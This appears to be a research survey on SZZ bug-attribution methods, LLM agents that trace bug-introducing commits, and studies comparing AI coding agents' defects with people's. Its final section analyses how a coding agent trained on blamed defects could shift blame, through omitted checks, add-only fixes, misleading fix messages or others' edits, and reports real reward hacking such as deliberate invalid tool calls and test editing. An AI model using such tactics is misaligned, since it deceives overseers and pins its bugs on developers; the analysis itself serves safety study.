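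In the running example, Ana's guard for disputed invoices removes no lines, so SZZ has no removed line to blame. An agent could still search the history for `LATE_FEE` and find the coding agent's commit B. The same search would work even if Ben had since re-indented line 8 or renamed `days_late`, so text search avoids some of the accidental shifts that affect line blame.

The number of candidate commits had little effect on the cost. F1 stayed above 0.80 for lists of up to 1,000 and fell to 0.72 for longer ones.

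Claude Code also rarely used line blame when it could search freely. Only 24 of its 1,808 Git commands were `git blame`. More than half of its runs began by listing the first lines of earlier commit messages, and in about 80% of runs it looked through the history before opening individual commits. In 62 of the 68 cases where all three runs gave the same answer, the runs followed different sequences of steps.

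Two experiments measured how much the agents depend on messages. Risse and Böhme withheld parts of the fix from SZZ-Agent on the 100 recent Linux fixes:

| What the agent saw of the fix | F1 |
|---|---|
| Message and diff | 0.81 |
| Message only | 0.77 |
| Diff only | 0.73 |
| Neither | 0.48 |

Either source was enough to beat LLM4SZZ, which scored 0.62 on these fixes. With neither, the agent did worse than basic SZZ, at 0.56.

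Kondo and colleagues deleted every commit message in the repository, including the fix's own. Claude Code's F1 fell from 0.771 to 0.751, a difference that was not statistically significant. The agent ran a third more commands, took 26% longer and cost 20% more, because it had to work out from the code what each commit did.

Neither experiment used false commit messages. An agent has to read the diff when there is no message, but a plausible false message may keep it from ever opening the commit that introduced the bug. Risse and Böhme acknowledge that their agents may rely on superficial cues, such as matching text, instead of understanding the bug. Someone who wanted to mislead such an agent could change those cues.

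All the accuracy figures in the comparison table come from ordinary open-source histories. They do not measure how accurately an agent would trace a bug if a developer or another agent had chosen names, messages and commit boundaries to hide where it came from.

### When the agent and the oracle disagree

Lyu and colleagues examined 50 wrong answers from AgentSZZ and found that most were near misses. In 24, the agent had chosen a plausible commit close to the right one in the code's history, and in 11 it had stopped at a later related commit, such as a refactoring. The agent reported high confidence in 40 of the 50, so discarding its low-confidence answers would remove few of these errors.

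Some of the disagreements may come from wrong labels rather than errors by the agent. Risse and Böhme studied the 13 Linux fixes for which Simple-SZZ-Agent's answers were counted as wrong in one test, and thought the developers' label was questionable in three. They are not kernel experts and could not be certain.

Kondo and colleagues examined the 22 fixes for which Claude Code had disagreed with the oracle in at least one of its three runs:

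| Reason for the disagreement | Fixes |
|---|---|
| Claude Code was wrong | 6 |
| The oracle was wrong | 7 |
| Both answers had support, or the label was incomplete | 9 |

In one of the six errors, Claude Code blamed an incomplete fix instead of the commit that removed a necessary setting. In another, it blamed the commit that added the code and overlooked a later change to the time-zone settings.

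One of the seven wrong labels concerned a bug in an app's Android code. The labeled commit affected only the iOS version, and the commit immediately before it had introduced the bug. The developer had probably copied the wrong identifier. Seven errors in 79 labels is about 9%, but the true rate could be higher because Kondo and colleagues looked for other bug-introducing commits only where Claude Code's answer differed from the label.

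Of the nine unclear cases, four involved one commit that contained a hidden fault and a later commit that triggered it. Two depended on whether a performance problem or a warning from a code-checking tool counts as a bug. In two more, the same change existed under different identifiers on different branches, like B and B′ in the running example. In the last, the fix repaired two bugs, but the oracle recorded the origin of only one.

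Kondo and colleagues then corrected four of the wrong labels. They removed the nine unclear fixes and three others whose correct label they could not establish. On the remaining 67 fixes, Claude Code's F1 rose from 0.771 to 0.938 and Simple-SZZ-Agent's from 0.696 to 0.826.

The higher figure somewhat overstates Claude Code's performance. It had disagreed with the oracle on all twelve of the removed fixes, and nobody searched in the same way for fixes that had unfairly counted against the other methods. The figure also covers only bugs with a single, agreed origin, and a company tracing its own bugs could not set the ambiguous 15% aside in advance.

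### Introducing a fault or triggering it

The four cases of hidden faults raise a question that better search cannot settle. Suppose the company's invoices have always had a due date, and Ana's line 7 subtracts that date from today's. In May the coding agent makes a commit, G, that lets staff save draft invoices without a due date. The next billing run crashes on line 7. Ana fixes the crash by making line 7 skip those invoices.

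Basic SZZ blames Ana's original commit A, because the fix changes her line. Her code had never handled a missing date, but it worked until commit G. A test of the billing run would pass before G and fail after it. Kondo and colleagues ran such tests on their four cases. Each test passed before the later commit, failed after it, and passed again after the fix.

The methods and oracles do not agree on whom to blame in such a case:

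- AgentSZZ's instructions tell the model to blame the commit that introduced faulty logic, and never one that merely exposed or triggered an existing bug. This points to Ana if her line was already faulty.
- The same instructions suggest asking whether the bug would exist without a given commit. Without either A or G there would be no crash, so the question does not separate them.
- Higo and colleagues' definition includes every commit that is necessary for the failure, so it would blame both A and G.
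- In the four cases that Kondo and colleagues tested, the oracle sometimes named the earlier commit and sometimes the later one.

Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues define a bug-introducing commit more precisely. They imagine a perfect test for the bug that could be run on every past version of the program. The test checks each version against the requirements and outside software of its own time, so old code does not fail for lacking something that was only needed later. The first-failing change is the one that produced the first version in the unbroken run of failures leading up to the fix. If the code in that change caused the failure, the change introduced the bug. If a new requirement or a change in outside software caused the failure, the bug has no introducing commit, and they call it extrinsic.

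Under this definition Ana is not to blame, because her line met the requirements when she wrote it. Whether the agent is to blame depends on whether G counts as faulty code or as a new requirement that line 7 did not yet meet. Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues judged a similar bug in Nova to be extrinsic. Developers had added a condition that needed information about disks, and many existing calls did not supply it because nothing had required it before.

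Other extrinsic bugs are clearer. ElasticSearch downloaded plug-ins from GitHub through its API. About seven months after that code was written, GitHub changed the API and the downloads stopped working. The fix changed the original lines, so basic SZZ would attribute the bug to the developer who wrote them, although the code was correct at the time.

Rodríguez-Pérez and colleagues classified 116 bugs by hand:

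| Origin of the bug | Nova | ElasticSearch |
|---|---|---|
| A commit introduced it, and they found the commit | 34 (60%) | 38 (64%) |
| A commit introduced it, but they could not find the commit | 4 (7%) | 7 (12%) |
| Extrinsic: no commit introduced it | 12 (21%) | 5 (9%) |
| Uncertain | 7 (12%) | 9 (15%) |

The researchers had no practical way to build perfect tests, so they reasoned through each one from the bug reports, reviews and code. The shares therefore depend on their judgement, and they could not classify 16 of the bugs. They suggest that Nova has more extrinsic bugs because it runs on many platforms, and changes to those platforms can break it.

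The Linux, GitHub and Apache oracles do not test how a method handles extrinsic bugs, because every fix in them is paired with a bug-introducing commit. Claude Code had a precision of 0.767 on the 79 Java fixes. If it had the same precision on other bugs that have a bug-introducing commit, but also named one commit for every extrinsic bug, its precision would fall to about 0.70 at ElasticSearch's rate of extrinsic bugs and 0.61 at Nova's. The actual loss could be smaller, because the prompt allows Claude Code to answer that no commit introduced the bug, which basic SZZ cannot do.

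## How does a blamed commit become a mark against an author or an AI agent?

SZZ returns a commit. Attributing the bug to a developer or an AI agent then requires looking up who wrote that commit, and Git's records often omit the agent. Every comparison of agents' defects with people's depends on this lookup. The studies published in 2026 also use different definitions of a defect, and their results conflict.

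### From a commit to its author

Every Git commit has an author field for whoever wrote the change and a committer field for whoever recorded it in its present form. The commit message may end with a trailer, a labelled line such as `Co-authored-by: Claude <noreply@anthropic.com>`. Rahman and colleagues note that Claude Code adds such a trailer by default when a developer commits its changes.

In the running example, the coding agent wrote the faulty late-fee condition in commit B. Line blame traces line 8 to B however the commit was made, but the mark can go to different people:

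| How the agent's work becomes commit B | Author field | Trailer | Mark goes to, by author field | Mark goes to, by author field and trailer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent commits it from its own account | agent | none | agent | agent |
| Ana commits it and the tool adds a trailer | Ana | agent | Ana | Ana and agent |
| Ana commits it without a trailer | Ana | none | Ana | Ana |
| Ana squashes her pull request and the new message drops the trailer | Ana | none | Ana | Ana |

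The committer field rarely helps. Rahman and colleagues checked it for 5,291 commits, and in 4,693 of them the committer was the account GitHub uses for changes made through its website, such as merges. None of the 5,291 commits had an agent as committer.

### How many agent commits a simple lookup misses

Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, counted agents' commits in World of Code, an archive that indexes more than 180 million Git repositories. They found four main kinds of trace:

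- a bot account, which the agent OpenHands uses for its commits
- text in the commit message, such as "Generated by Replit"
- a suffix on the developer's name, such as "(aider)", which marked 25,215 commits by 355 developers
- nothing but a configuration file in the project. GitHub Copilot had such files in 92,276 projects but left a trace in fewer than 0.5% of commits.

An AI agent can leave several kinds of trace, and the one that is easiest to search for may be the least common. In an archive snapshot from October 2025, Khosravani and Mockus found 850,157 commits by Claude Code. They found only 28,154 (3.3%) by looking up its bot account and identified the rest from commit messages. A defect count based on the bot account alone would have attributed bugs in the other 97% to developers.

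The total could be too low because it leaves out commits in which the agent left no trace, or too high because it includes some false matches. Khosravani and Mockus checked 80 message matches by hand, covering several agents, and found that 75% were correct. Even if a quarter of the message matches for Claude Code were wrong, the bot account would cover only about 4% of its commits.

Names cause false matches too. A search for authors called Claude found people with that name. The agent accounted for none of the eight matches in one sample and four of the eight in another. Rahman and colleagues avoid searching for company names inside usernames, because that would count a person whose username ends in "-openai" as an agent.

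Squashed merges also remove evidence by erasing an agent's name from the commit record. AIDev, a dataset of 932,791 pull requests by five coding agents, contains 814,522 from OpenAI's Codex, but Khosravani and Mockus found only 843 Codex commits in the archive. They attribute the gap to squashed merges. The pattern is reversed for Claude Code, which has 5,137 pull requests in AIDev and 850,157 commits in the archive.

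Studies of pull requests therefore score largely different agents from studies of commits, and they may also cover different work by the same agent. For Devin, an agent that takes on whole tasks and appears in both records, new features made up 45% of pull requests but only 21% of commits, while fixes made up 27% of pull requests and 46% of commits.

Labels for whole pull requests have their own errors. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Will It Survive?*, audited 325 merged pull requests that AIDev attributes to agents:

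| Who made the substantive changes | Share of pull requests |
|---|---|
| The agent alone | 67.1% |
| The agent and a person | 21.8% |
| A person alone | 6.2% |
| Unclear | 4.9% |

If a study treats a shared pull request as the agent's, the person's mistakes also count against the agent. The human group is also mixed. In their later study, Rahman and colleagues estimate that 5.5% of its pull requests show signs that an AI tool wrote the code or the description. Another 21.0% came from automation bots, such as programs that update dependencies, although the bots contributed very few lines.

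A study that fails to recognise some agent commits counts them as human, which distorts the comparison. Suppose an agent and a group of people each make 1,000 commits, and SZZ correctly blames 10% of the agent's commits and 5% of the people's for bugs that were later fixed. If the study recognises only 33 of the agent's commits, and those 33 are typical, the agent's rate stays at 10%. But the human group now includes 967 agent commits, so its rate rises to about 7.5%. The agent then appears about 1.3 times as likely as the people to introduce a bug, when it is actually twice as likely.

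### Three ways to compare agents' defects with people's

#### Matched pull requests

Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026), in *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, compared merged agent and human pull requests from popular Python projects in AIDev. They divided the time between a project's first and last agent pull request into four equal parts. From each part they took equal numbers of both kinds, choosing at random from the larger group, for a total of 2,275 of each.

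A pull request counted as bug-inducing if the study later traced a defect to its changes. By this measure, agents' pull requests introduced bugs about as often as people's or less often, and most of the differences were not statistically significant.

Agents and people can do different kinds of work even when they are matched by project and period. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that developers mainly gave agents repetitive, well-defined tasks, such as documentation and dependency updates, which may cause fewer bugs whoever does them. The comparison also covers only code that reviewers accepted. Reviewers rejected 23% of the agents' pull requests and about 15% of people's, so they may have kept out some of the agents' worst code before it could cause a bug.

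#### The previous commit to the same file

Khosravani and Mockus used a looser measure, which they call an SZZ ratio. For each bug fix by a person, they checked whether an agent had made the previous commit to the same file. They then divided the share of fixes for which this was true by the agent's share of all the project's commits:

SZZ ratio = (share of human bug fixes that directly follow an agent's commit to the same file) / (agent's share of all commits)

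A ratio below 1 means the agent's commits come just before bug fixes less often than their number would predict. The ratio was 0.33 for Claude Code, 0.38 for OpenHands and 0.56 for Aider.

The SZZ ratio looks at the previous commit to the file rather than tracing lines. Ana's original fix changes only line 8 of `billing.py`, which the agent wrote in February, so SZZ blames the agent. But the previous commit to that file was Ben's reminder letter commit in March, so the SZZ ratio counts the fix as following a person's commit.

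Khosravani and Mockus checked their measure against line blame on 357 cases, each pairing a human bug fix with one file it changed. The two methods agreed 99% of the time on whether an agent or a person had made the earlier change. However, line blame attributed that change to an agent in only 1.1% of the cases, so always attributing it to a person would have produced the same level of agreement.

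The ratio also ignores every bug that an agent fixed, including those in its own code. If agents often repair their own mistakes, the omission makes them look better. The archive also lacked 15% to 46% of the commits from the most recent period, so the previous commit in the archive was often not the real one. Khosravani and Mockus call these ratios their weakest evidence on code quality.

#### Lines that a bug fix later changes

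Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, traced lines of code forwards in time instead of back from a fix. For each line that agents and people added to 182 repositories between May 2025 and May 2026, they found the first later commit that changed or deleted it. They classified the purpose of that commit with a set of rules, and used a language model for the unclear cases.

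Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. Xia and Miller then compared lines within the same repository, adjusting for file type, and reported hazard ratios, which compare how fast two groups of lines change at any given time. The ratio for bug fixes was 1.51 (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 2.16), meaning that bug fixes changed agents' lines at a rate about 51% higher than people's. For all changes combined, the ratio was 1.11, which was not significantly different from 1.

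Like basic SZZ, this method can attribute a bug to the wrong author when the fix is tangled or when someone edited the faulty line before the fix, and it misses fixes that only add lines.

Xia and Miller also compared agents with people without relying on tracing, by running Semgrep, a tool that searches code for security weaknesses, on the changed files before and after each commit. Per line of source code, agents introduced 1.14 times as many warnings as people and 1.51 times as many serious ones. Some of these warnings may be false alarms, but later edits cannot change which author they are attributed to.

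In some projects, later commits changed agents' lines much sooner than people's, and in others much later. Agents' code tended to need more changes, relative to people's, in projects that merged more pull requests without review. The hazard ratio for agents' code was about 6% higher for each additional 10 percentage points in the share of unreviewed pull requests. This association does not show that more review would have reduced the changes.

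### Eighty-eight analyses of the same code

To see how much such results depend on method, Rahman and colleagues analysed their 854,139 lines of code, from 2,802 merged pull requests in AIDev, in 88 ways. The results concern how long code lasts before any kind of change, not how many bugs it contains.

The researchers compared people's code with two groups of agent code. One came from Devin, and the other from four agents that developers supervise more closely: Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code. For each group they combined different answers to these questions:

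- Which lines should the study include, and how should it follow them?
- Should each line, each pull request or each block of adjacent lines count once?
- Does a change to names, values or formatting count?
- Should the comparison cover all repositories together, or only code within the same repository?

Some combinations were impossible, which left 44 analyses for each group.

#### Tracking and counting

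Tracking a line by its number in the file can make text inserted above it look like a change to the line itself. In a manual check of 299 lines, Rahman and colleagues estimated that only 35.9% of the changes found this way were real, compared with 98.7% for a tracker that used line blame and recognised moved code. On the same sample of lines, Devin's hazard ratio was 0.99 with line numbers and 1.29 with the more accurate tracker. A ratio above 1 means that Devin's lines changed sooner than people's.

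Devin's hazard ratio also depended on what the researchers counted. It was 0.90 when each line counted once, 1.19 when each pull request did, and 1.56 when each block did. Most of the difference comes from one pull request with 36,537 lines, which made up 41.7% of all Devin's lines in the comparison. Later commits changed only 4.8% of that pull request's lines. When the researchers kept only pull requests they could follow for at least eight months, this one dropped out, and the ratio per line rose to 1.70.

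Copied and generated files had an even larger effect. Projects often rebuild such files in bulk, and 96% of their lines were in human pull requests, so including them made people's code appear to change far more often than agents' code. The hazard ratio for both groups of agents was just under 0.4 with these files and about 0.9 without them.

#### Estimating the error

The most important choice in analyzing Devin was how to estimate statistical error. One commit can change thousands of lines, so those lines are not independent evidence. Treating them as independent made the confidence intervals for Devin's lines about 50 times too narrow.

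The table shows how many of the 22 analyses in each row found that agents' code changed later than people's, found no significant difference, or found that it changed sooner:

| Agents and comparison | Lines treated as independent | Errors grouped by pull request | Errors grouped by repository |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised agents, all repositories together | 21 / 0 / 1 | 13 / 9 / 0 | 13 / 9 / 0 |
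| Supervised agents, within repositories | 21 / 0 / 1 | 12 / 9 / 1 | 11 / 10 / 1 |
| Devin, all repositories together | 5 / 2 / 15 | 0 / 13 / 9 | 1 / 18 / 3 |
| Devin, within repositories | 11 / 4 / 7 | 1 / 20 / 1 | 0 / 22 / 0 |

The result for supervised agents holds up. With errors grouped by repository, their code changed later than people's in 24 of the 44 analyses and sooner in only one, which used line numbers to follow blocks of code. To test whether chance could explain the pattern, Rahman and colleagues shuffled the agent and human labels 500 times, which rarely produced as many "later" results (p = 0.008). Copilot accounts for most of the effect. It was the only agent with a significant result of its own when the researchers compared lines within repositories.

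The evidence doesn't establish whether Devin's code changes sooner than people's. When lines were treated as independent, 15 of the 22 analyses of all repositories together found that it did. When standard errors were grouped by repository, only three did, no more than with shuffled labels. This does not show that Devin's code lasts as long as people's, because only 31 repositories contained both, and the comparison within repositories could reliably detect only a difference of about threefold or more.

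#### Deciding which changes are bug fixes

Rahman and colleagues also repeated Xia and Miller's comparison of corrective changes, which are mostly bug fixes, on their own data. The hazard ratio for agents' code was 0.68 when they identified these changes mainly by keywords, and 1.37 when they used language models. Neither result was statistically significant, but they differed in direction. Xia and Miller's figure was 1.49.

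The language models agreed with human labels more closely than the keyword rules did. The models' Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was about 0.70, compared with 0.38 for the rules. Two people scored 0.68 against each other. Xia and Miller's mix of rules and a language model scored 0.94 on 100 commits, so these keyword rules may be a poor guide to the accuracy of their rules.

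A commit in the `lingo.dev` project restyled 128 lines that Devin had written. Its message begins "fix: update PHP SDK code style to fix failing workflow", so the keyword rules counted it as a bug fix. An SZZ method that found fixes by keyword would do the same, and basic SZZ would then blame Devin for code that needed only a change of style.

Even the trailer that credits an agent can cause changes to be misclassified. *Will It Survive?* searched commit messages for words that suggest preventive work, such as testing and security. When the search allowed matches inside longer words, "auth" matched "Co-authored-by", and the share of changes to agents' code that appeared preventive rose from 3.9% to 29.7%.

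After correcting for the language models' errors, Rahman and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of the commits that changed each group's code were corrective: 24.0% for supervised agents, 24.4% for Devin and 23.6% for people. These figures measure the share of later changes that were repairs, not the number of bugs per line. They don't suggest that this share is larger for agents' code, but they don't rule out the higher rate that Xia and Miller found.

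### Do agents or people repair agents' code?

Published answers range from mostly people to mostly agents. The table includes two studies by Sawada and colleagues and by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, as Rahman and colleagues summarise them:

| Study | What it counted | Share made by agents |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Commits that changed agents' code for any reason | 12.3% |
| Sawada and colleagues | Later work on files that agents created | About 17% |
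| Xia and Miller | Lines of agents' code that bug fixes changed | Close to half |
| Takerngsaksiri and colleagues | Confirmed fixes to agents' pull requests within 30 days | 69.6%, all by the agent that wrote the code |

The agents' share is low in the studies that counted every kind of change and higher in those that counted only repairs. Rahman and colleagues' data do not support one possible explanation for this difference, that agents do little general maintenance but often fix their own bugs. Language models classified 14% to 16% of the changes that agents made to Devin's code as corrective, compared with 23% to 26% of those that people made.

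The rule for recognising agents explains little of the conflict. Rahman and colleagues normally looked only at the author field. When they also counted trailers that name an agent, the agents' share of changes rose from 12.3% to 16.3%. Xia and Miller counted trailers from the start, but their figure is still about three times as high.

The projects and dates may matter more. Xia and Miller chose repositories where agents had been active for at least three months, and followed them until May 2026. Rahman and colleagues followed code merged before August 2025 only until the end of that year, so agents had less time to take over maintenance. Nobody has yet applied both definitions of a repair to the same repositories.

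Agents' share of the changes also depends on the unit counted and the period covered. Agents made 5.7% of the changes to Devin's code when Rahman and colleagues counted lines over the whole study, but 29.9% when they counted follow-up pull requests in the first week.

When an agent changed code written by an agent, the code was usually its own. Devin made 85 of the 88 agent commits that changed Devin's code, typically within three days of the merge. Copilot usually changed its own code about six weeks after the merge.

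Some of these quick returns continue the original work rather than repair it. Rahman and colleagues read 20 of Devin's commits to its own code and found that 14 belonged to the original work. Seven continued the same feature or fix, and the other seven were the next in a series of similar pull requests. Treating every early follow-up as a repair would count such unfinished work as evidence of bugs.

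## How could a coding agent trained on blamed defects shift them to others?

Studies of coding agents' defects count the defects blamed on agents after the code is written. If a company also used that blame as a negative reward in training, the agent would be writing part of the commit history used to calculate its reward.

### What the penalty rewards

Let p be the chance that a commit contains a bug that somebody later fixes, and q the chance that the tracing rule then blames that commit. If each blamed defect costs λ points, then

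expected attributed-defect penalty per commit = λ × p × q

The company wants p to fall, but training lowers the product, whichever factor falls.

Lyu and colleagues measured a recall of 0.58 for basic SZZ on the Linux kernel, which gives a realistic starting value for q. Suppose that a merged commit earns one point, a blamed defect costs five, and one commit in ten contains a bug:

| | p | q | Bugs per 1,000 commits | Bugs blamed on the agent | Penalty per commit |
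|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.10 | 0.58 | 100 | 58 | 0.29 |
| Half as many bugs | 0.05 | 0.58 | 50 | 29 | 0.145 |
| Same bugs, traced half as often | 0.10 | 0.29 | 100 | 29 | 0.145 |
| More bugs, traced half as often | 0.15 | 0.29 | 150 | 44 | 0.22 |

An agent earns the same reward for halving the number of bugs it writes as for halving the share of its bugs that SZZ traces to it. In the last row, the agent writes 50% more bugs than at the start but still receives a smaller penalty.

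The value of q depends on the code as well as the rule. In the Linux data, basic SZZ identifies no commit to blame for the 17% of fixes that only add lines, and its recall on the rest is about 0.70. If g is the share of an agent's bugs that people repair by only adding lines, q is roughly 0.70 × (1 − g). Doubling g to 35% would lower q from 0.58 to 0.46 and cut the penalty by about a fifth without preventing any bugs. R-SZZ and L-SZZ have a lower q to begin with because their recalls on the same fixes are 0.45 and 0.43.

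The chance p can also fall while the number of bugs stays the same, because it counts only bugs that somebody fixes. An agent that also sorts incoming bug reports could lower p by labeling some of them as improvement requests.

The formula leaves out wrongful blame. Basic SZZ flagged an average of 1.76 commits for each Linux fix it could trace, and its precision was only 0.42. If f is the expected number of times a commit is wrongly blamed, the full penalty is λ × (p × q + f). An agent can reduce f by avoiding code that people often fix, even when that code needs work.

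### Why this needs no intent to deceive

Reinforcement learning makes behaviour more likely when it earns more reward than the alternatives. Du, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *LEGO-RL*, describe a training system for coding agents that attempts each task several times and scores every attempt against the others:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely.

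Suppose the agent attempts the late-fee task eight times and makes the same mistake every time, but the tracing rule would blame only six of the attempts. Those six get a reward of −1 and the other two get 0. The average is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the unblamed attempts have an advantage of about +1.7 and the blamed ones about −0.6. The update favours the two unblamed attempts, although they contain the same bug as the other six.

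If the rule had blamed all eight, their rewards would be equal and the agent would learn nothing from the task. So when an agent always gets a task wrong, it can learn from this penalty only through differences in who gets blamed. The calculation is the same whether or not the agent has any notion of blame.

Training can only reinforce behaviour that the agent sometimes shows, and agents already make edits that move blame. For example, *Agentic Refactoring* found refactorings in agents' commits whose messages did not mention them. Agents do not seem to overuse such edits at present. *Refactoring Runaway* (2026) compared patches that people wrote to resolve reported issues with patches from agents, across three agent frameworks and twelve language models, and found that people refactored more often.

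### Three places where an agent can influence the result

An agent can affect which commit is blamed through the form of its own commit, later edits to the same lines, and the fix and its message. The table applies the published rules to the late-fee bug and its variants, assuming a refactoring filter like RA-SZZ with a detector that works on Python. The last column covers a language model that searches commit messages and diffs. This method follows no fixed rule, so the entries in that column are judgements.

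| What happens | Basic SZZ | R-SZZ | L-SZZ | Refactoring filter | Message-reading method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana makes her one-line fix | agent | agent | agent | agent | agent |
| **Own commit:** the agent makes the mistake while moving Ana's code | agent | agent | agent | Ana | probably agent |
| **Own commit:** the agent leaves out a check | nobody | nobody | nobody | nobody | probably agent |
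| **Later edit:** a commit in Ben's name renames a variable on line 8 | Ben | Ben | Ben | agent | probably agent |
| **Fix:** it also renames `invoice` | agent, Ana, Ben | Ben | Ana | agent | probably agent |
| **Fix:** it only adds a line | nobody | nobody | nobody | nobody | probably agent |
| **Fix:** its message does not mark it as a fix | nobody | nobody | nobody | nobody | nobody |

#### The agent's own commit

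When the agent mistypes the operator while moving Ana's correct code, the diff still shows the changed operator, but a reviewer has to compare the moved code with the original to notice it.

A bug caused by missing code is harder to trace. If Ana fixes it by inserting a single line, the line-based rules have no changed or deleted line to trace back. Higo and colleagues tested SZZ tools and advise researchers to expect no label from them for such a bug.

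The agent's commit then looks like any other small feature, so nothing in the record shows that blame has moved. A penalty based on these rules falls on wrong conditions far more often than on missing ones. Over many commits, the penalty could train the agent to write fewer checks, including the input checks that keep software secure.

When a fix traces back to several candidate commits, L-SZZ blames the largest, so an agent that divides its work into small commits escapes blame more often. Because small commits are also good practice, nobody could tell from the history why the agent made them.

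#### Later edits to the same lines

Nine of Higo and colleagues' artificial histories contain a refactoring, move or rename after the bug. Token-level SZZ was correct on six of them, and no other configuration was correct on more than three.

Blame for a defect shifts from the agent to someone else only if the edit is committed under that person's name. If the agent makes the edit from its own account, blame moves from one of its commits to another and its total stays the same. If the company also scores each working session separately, the session that tidied the line is penalized for a bug that an earlier session wrote. Training would then discourage the agent from tidying its own code.

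SZZ blames Ben if he accepts the agent's suggested rename and commits it without a trailer. It can also blame him if he reformats the file because the agent's code did not follow the project's style. A penalty for blamed defects could therefore favour untidy code, because it leads other people to edit the faulty lines. If Ben makes the edit after the accountant's report, SZZ with a strict date filter blames nobody.

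Ben's commit stays in the history, and rerunning line blame from the version before it leads back to the agent. But someone would only do this if they suspected that Ben's edit was harmless.

Rewriting the history changes the record more directly. *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories* (2025) found altered histories in 1.22 million repositories. Most of the alterations changed the contents of files, and the next most common kind changed only metadata such as author names, commit messages and timestamps. The author name determines who gets the blame, and the timestamps determine which candidate commit is the most recent.

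Developers rewrite histories for ordinary reasons, such as removing a password, so a rewritten history is weak evidence of blame shifting. Rewriting a commit gives it and all the commits after it new identifiers, so anyone with an older copy of the repository can detect the change by comparing the two copies.

#### The fix and its message

Agents sometimes repair their own code, which lets them write the diff that SZZ starts from. An agent could correct the late fee by leaving line 8 alone and adding another line:

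```
      if days_late > 30: total += LATE_FEE
+     if days_late == 30: total += LATE_FEE
```

The fee now applies at 30 days or more, but the fix removes no lines, so the four line-based rules blame nobody. The fix leaves a clumsy pair of conditions that a reviewer would probably ask the agent to combine. If somebody combines them later, that commit will remove line 8, but SZZ will trace the line only if the commit looks like a bug fix.

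Renaming `invoice` in the same commit as Ana's one-line fix doesn't change the agent's penalty under basic SZZ. The rename helps the agent only if the company penalizes a single commit or divides the penalty among the commits or lines that SZZ identifies. The rename adds six unrelated changed lines to the fix, but unrelated changes are common enough in honest fixes that these would attract little attention.

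A fix's commit message can prevent SZZ from starting a trace. A commit called "Adjust late-fee threshold", with no bug number, contains none of the words that SZZ tools usually search for. If the company finds fixes through keywords or links to its bug tracker, no method will examine this commit, including a language model that needs a known fix to start from. The bug report may then be closed without a linked commit, but that happens often in ordinary projects.

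Once a method has the fix, the clues in the fix message can also steer its search for the commit that introduced the bug, and whoever writes the fix chooses those clues. *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* found extra clues in 32 fix messages. Of these, 17 described the change that introduced the bug, 11 linked to an issue or pull request, six pointed to the author and five to a date.

An agent could therefore write a message that wrongly blames Ben's reminder letter for the defect. A method that carefully analyzes the diffs should rule that out, because Ben's commit never changed the late-fee condition. Nobody has measured how often such a message would still lead the method to the wrong commit.

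### The nearest evidence from real training

The closest public examples are of models exploiting other gaps in scoring. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how the company Cursor trains Composer, the coding model in its editor. Cursor converts users' reactions to the model's work into rewards and releases an updated version as often as every five hours.

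Cursor originally discarded any training example in which its Composer model made an invalid tool call, meaning a malformed request to read a file or run a command. The model learned to deliberately make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because discarded examples earned no negative reward. Cursor responded by counting invalid calls as negative examples.

A second gap was that part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so Composer received no penalty for code it didn't write. It began to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. The reward never began to discourage this habit, and Jackson and colleagues say the rate of editing would have fallen steeply if they hadn't intervened. They noticed the change through monitoring and adjusted the reward.

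Both cases resemble a fall in q more than a fall in p. The broken calls removed failures from the score without making the model better at the tasks, much as SZZ misses a bug when the fix only adds lines. The postponed edits show that a model can respond to a penalty that applies to written code but not to missing code, and a penalty based on basic SZZ would also be of this kind.

Such exploits are common when the environment allows them. Du and colleagues recorded how often agents took shortcuts in coding tasks before the researchers added defences:

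| Shortcut | Rate |
|---|---|
| Reading the Git history, which could reveal the answer | 4.6% to 20.5% |
| Editing the test files | 2.4% to 19.4% |
| Downloading the reference fix | 1.9% |

They responded by hiding the history, withholding the tests until grading and blocking network access.

Exploits can also make up a larger share of successful attempts than of all attempts. *Maco-RL* (2026) reports a training run in which models copied solutions that the environment had left exposed. They did this in 12.33% of all attempts at one group of tasks, but in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward. Training reinforces rewarded attempts, so copying had more than three times as much weight in training as its overall frequency suggests.

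*What Broke & Why* (2026) shows that an agent's measured reward can rise while its work gets worse. The agent was trained on the sum of five rewards, one for correct answers and the others for behaviour such as avoiding redundant steps. Around step 1,302, the behaviour scores were still rising while accuracy had begun to fall. A reward that adds points for merged code and subtracts points for blamed defects is also a sum, so an agent can raise the total without improving the part the company cares about.

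None of these agents edited a project's history to shift blame. They exploited scores they received soon after the work, whereas a bug may take months to be found.

There is also some evidence that language models do not already tend to blame others. *Audit Without Verification* (2026) asked models working in a chain to identify the link where a defect had entered. When the defect was a missing document, GPT-4.1 Mini named the first link in 95% of cases, regardless of where the defect had entered. The study tested whether the models were trying to clear themselves and rejected that explanation. It measured how models answer when asked, so it does not show what they would do after being trained with a penalty for defects blamed on them.

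### Reasons to doubt that training would produce it

The long delay between a bug's introduction and its fix is the main practical obstacle to training on blamed defects. Composer's users usually react within an hour of a suggested edit, but the late-fee bug entered the code in February and Ana fixed it in April. At Cursor's fastest pace, nearly 300 new versions of the model could appear in two months, so the penalty would apply to a commit from a much older version.

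Jackson and colleagues avoid such old data because it makes training harder and, they say, increases the risk of pushing a behaviour beyond the point where it helps. Delay would therefore weaken the pressure on the agent, but it could also make any remaining training less reliable. Comparing eight attempts is also a problem, because a real project merges only one of them and nobody learns what would have happened with the other seven.

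A company could get around the delay by training a second model to predict later outcomes. *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (2026) trained a similar model on code survival, the share of an agent's code that remains in the final merged change. That model scored 0.69 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.58 for a model trained to predict whether the pull request would merge.

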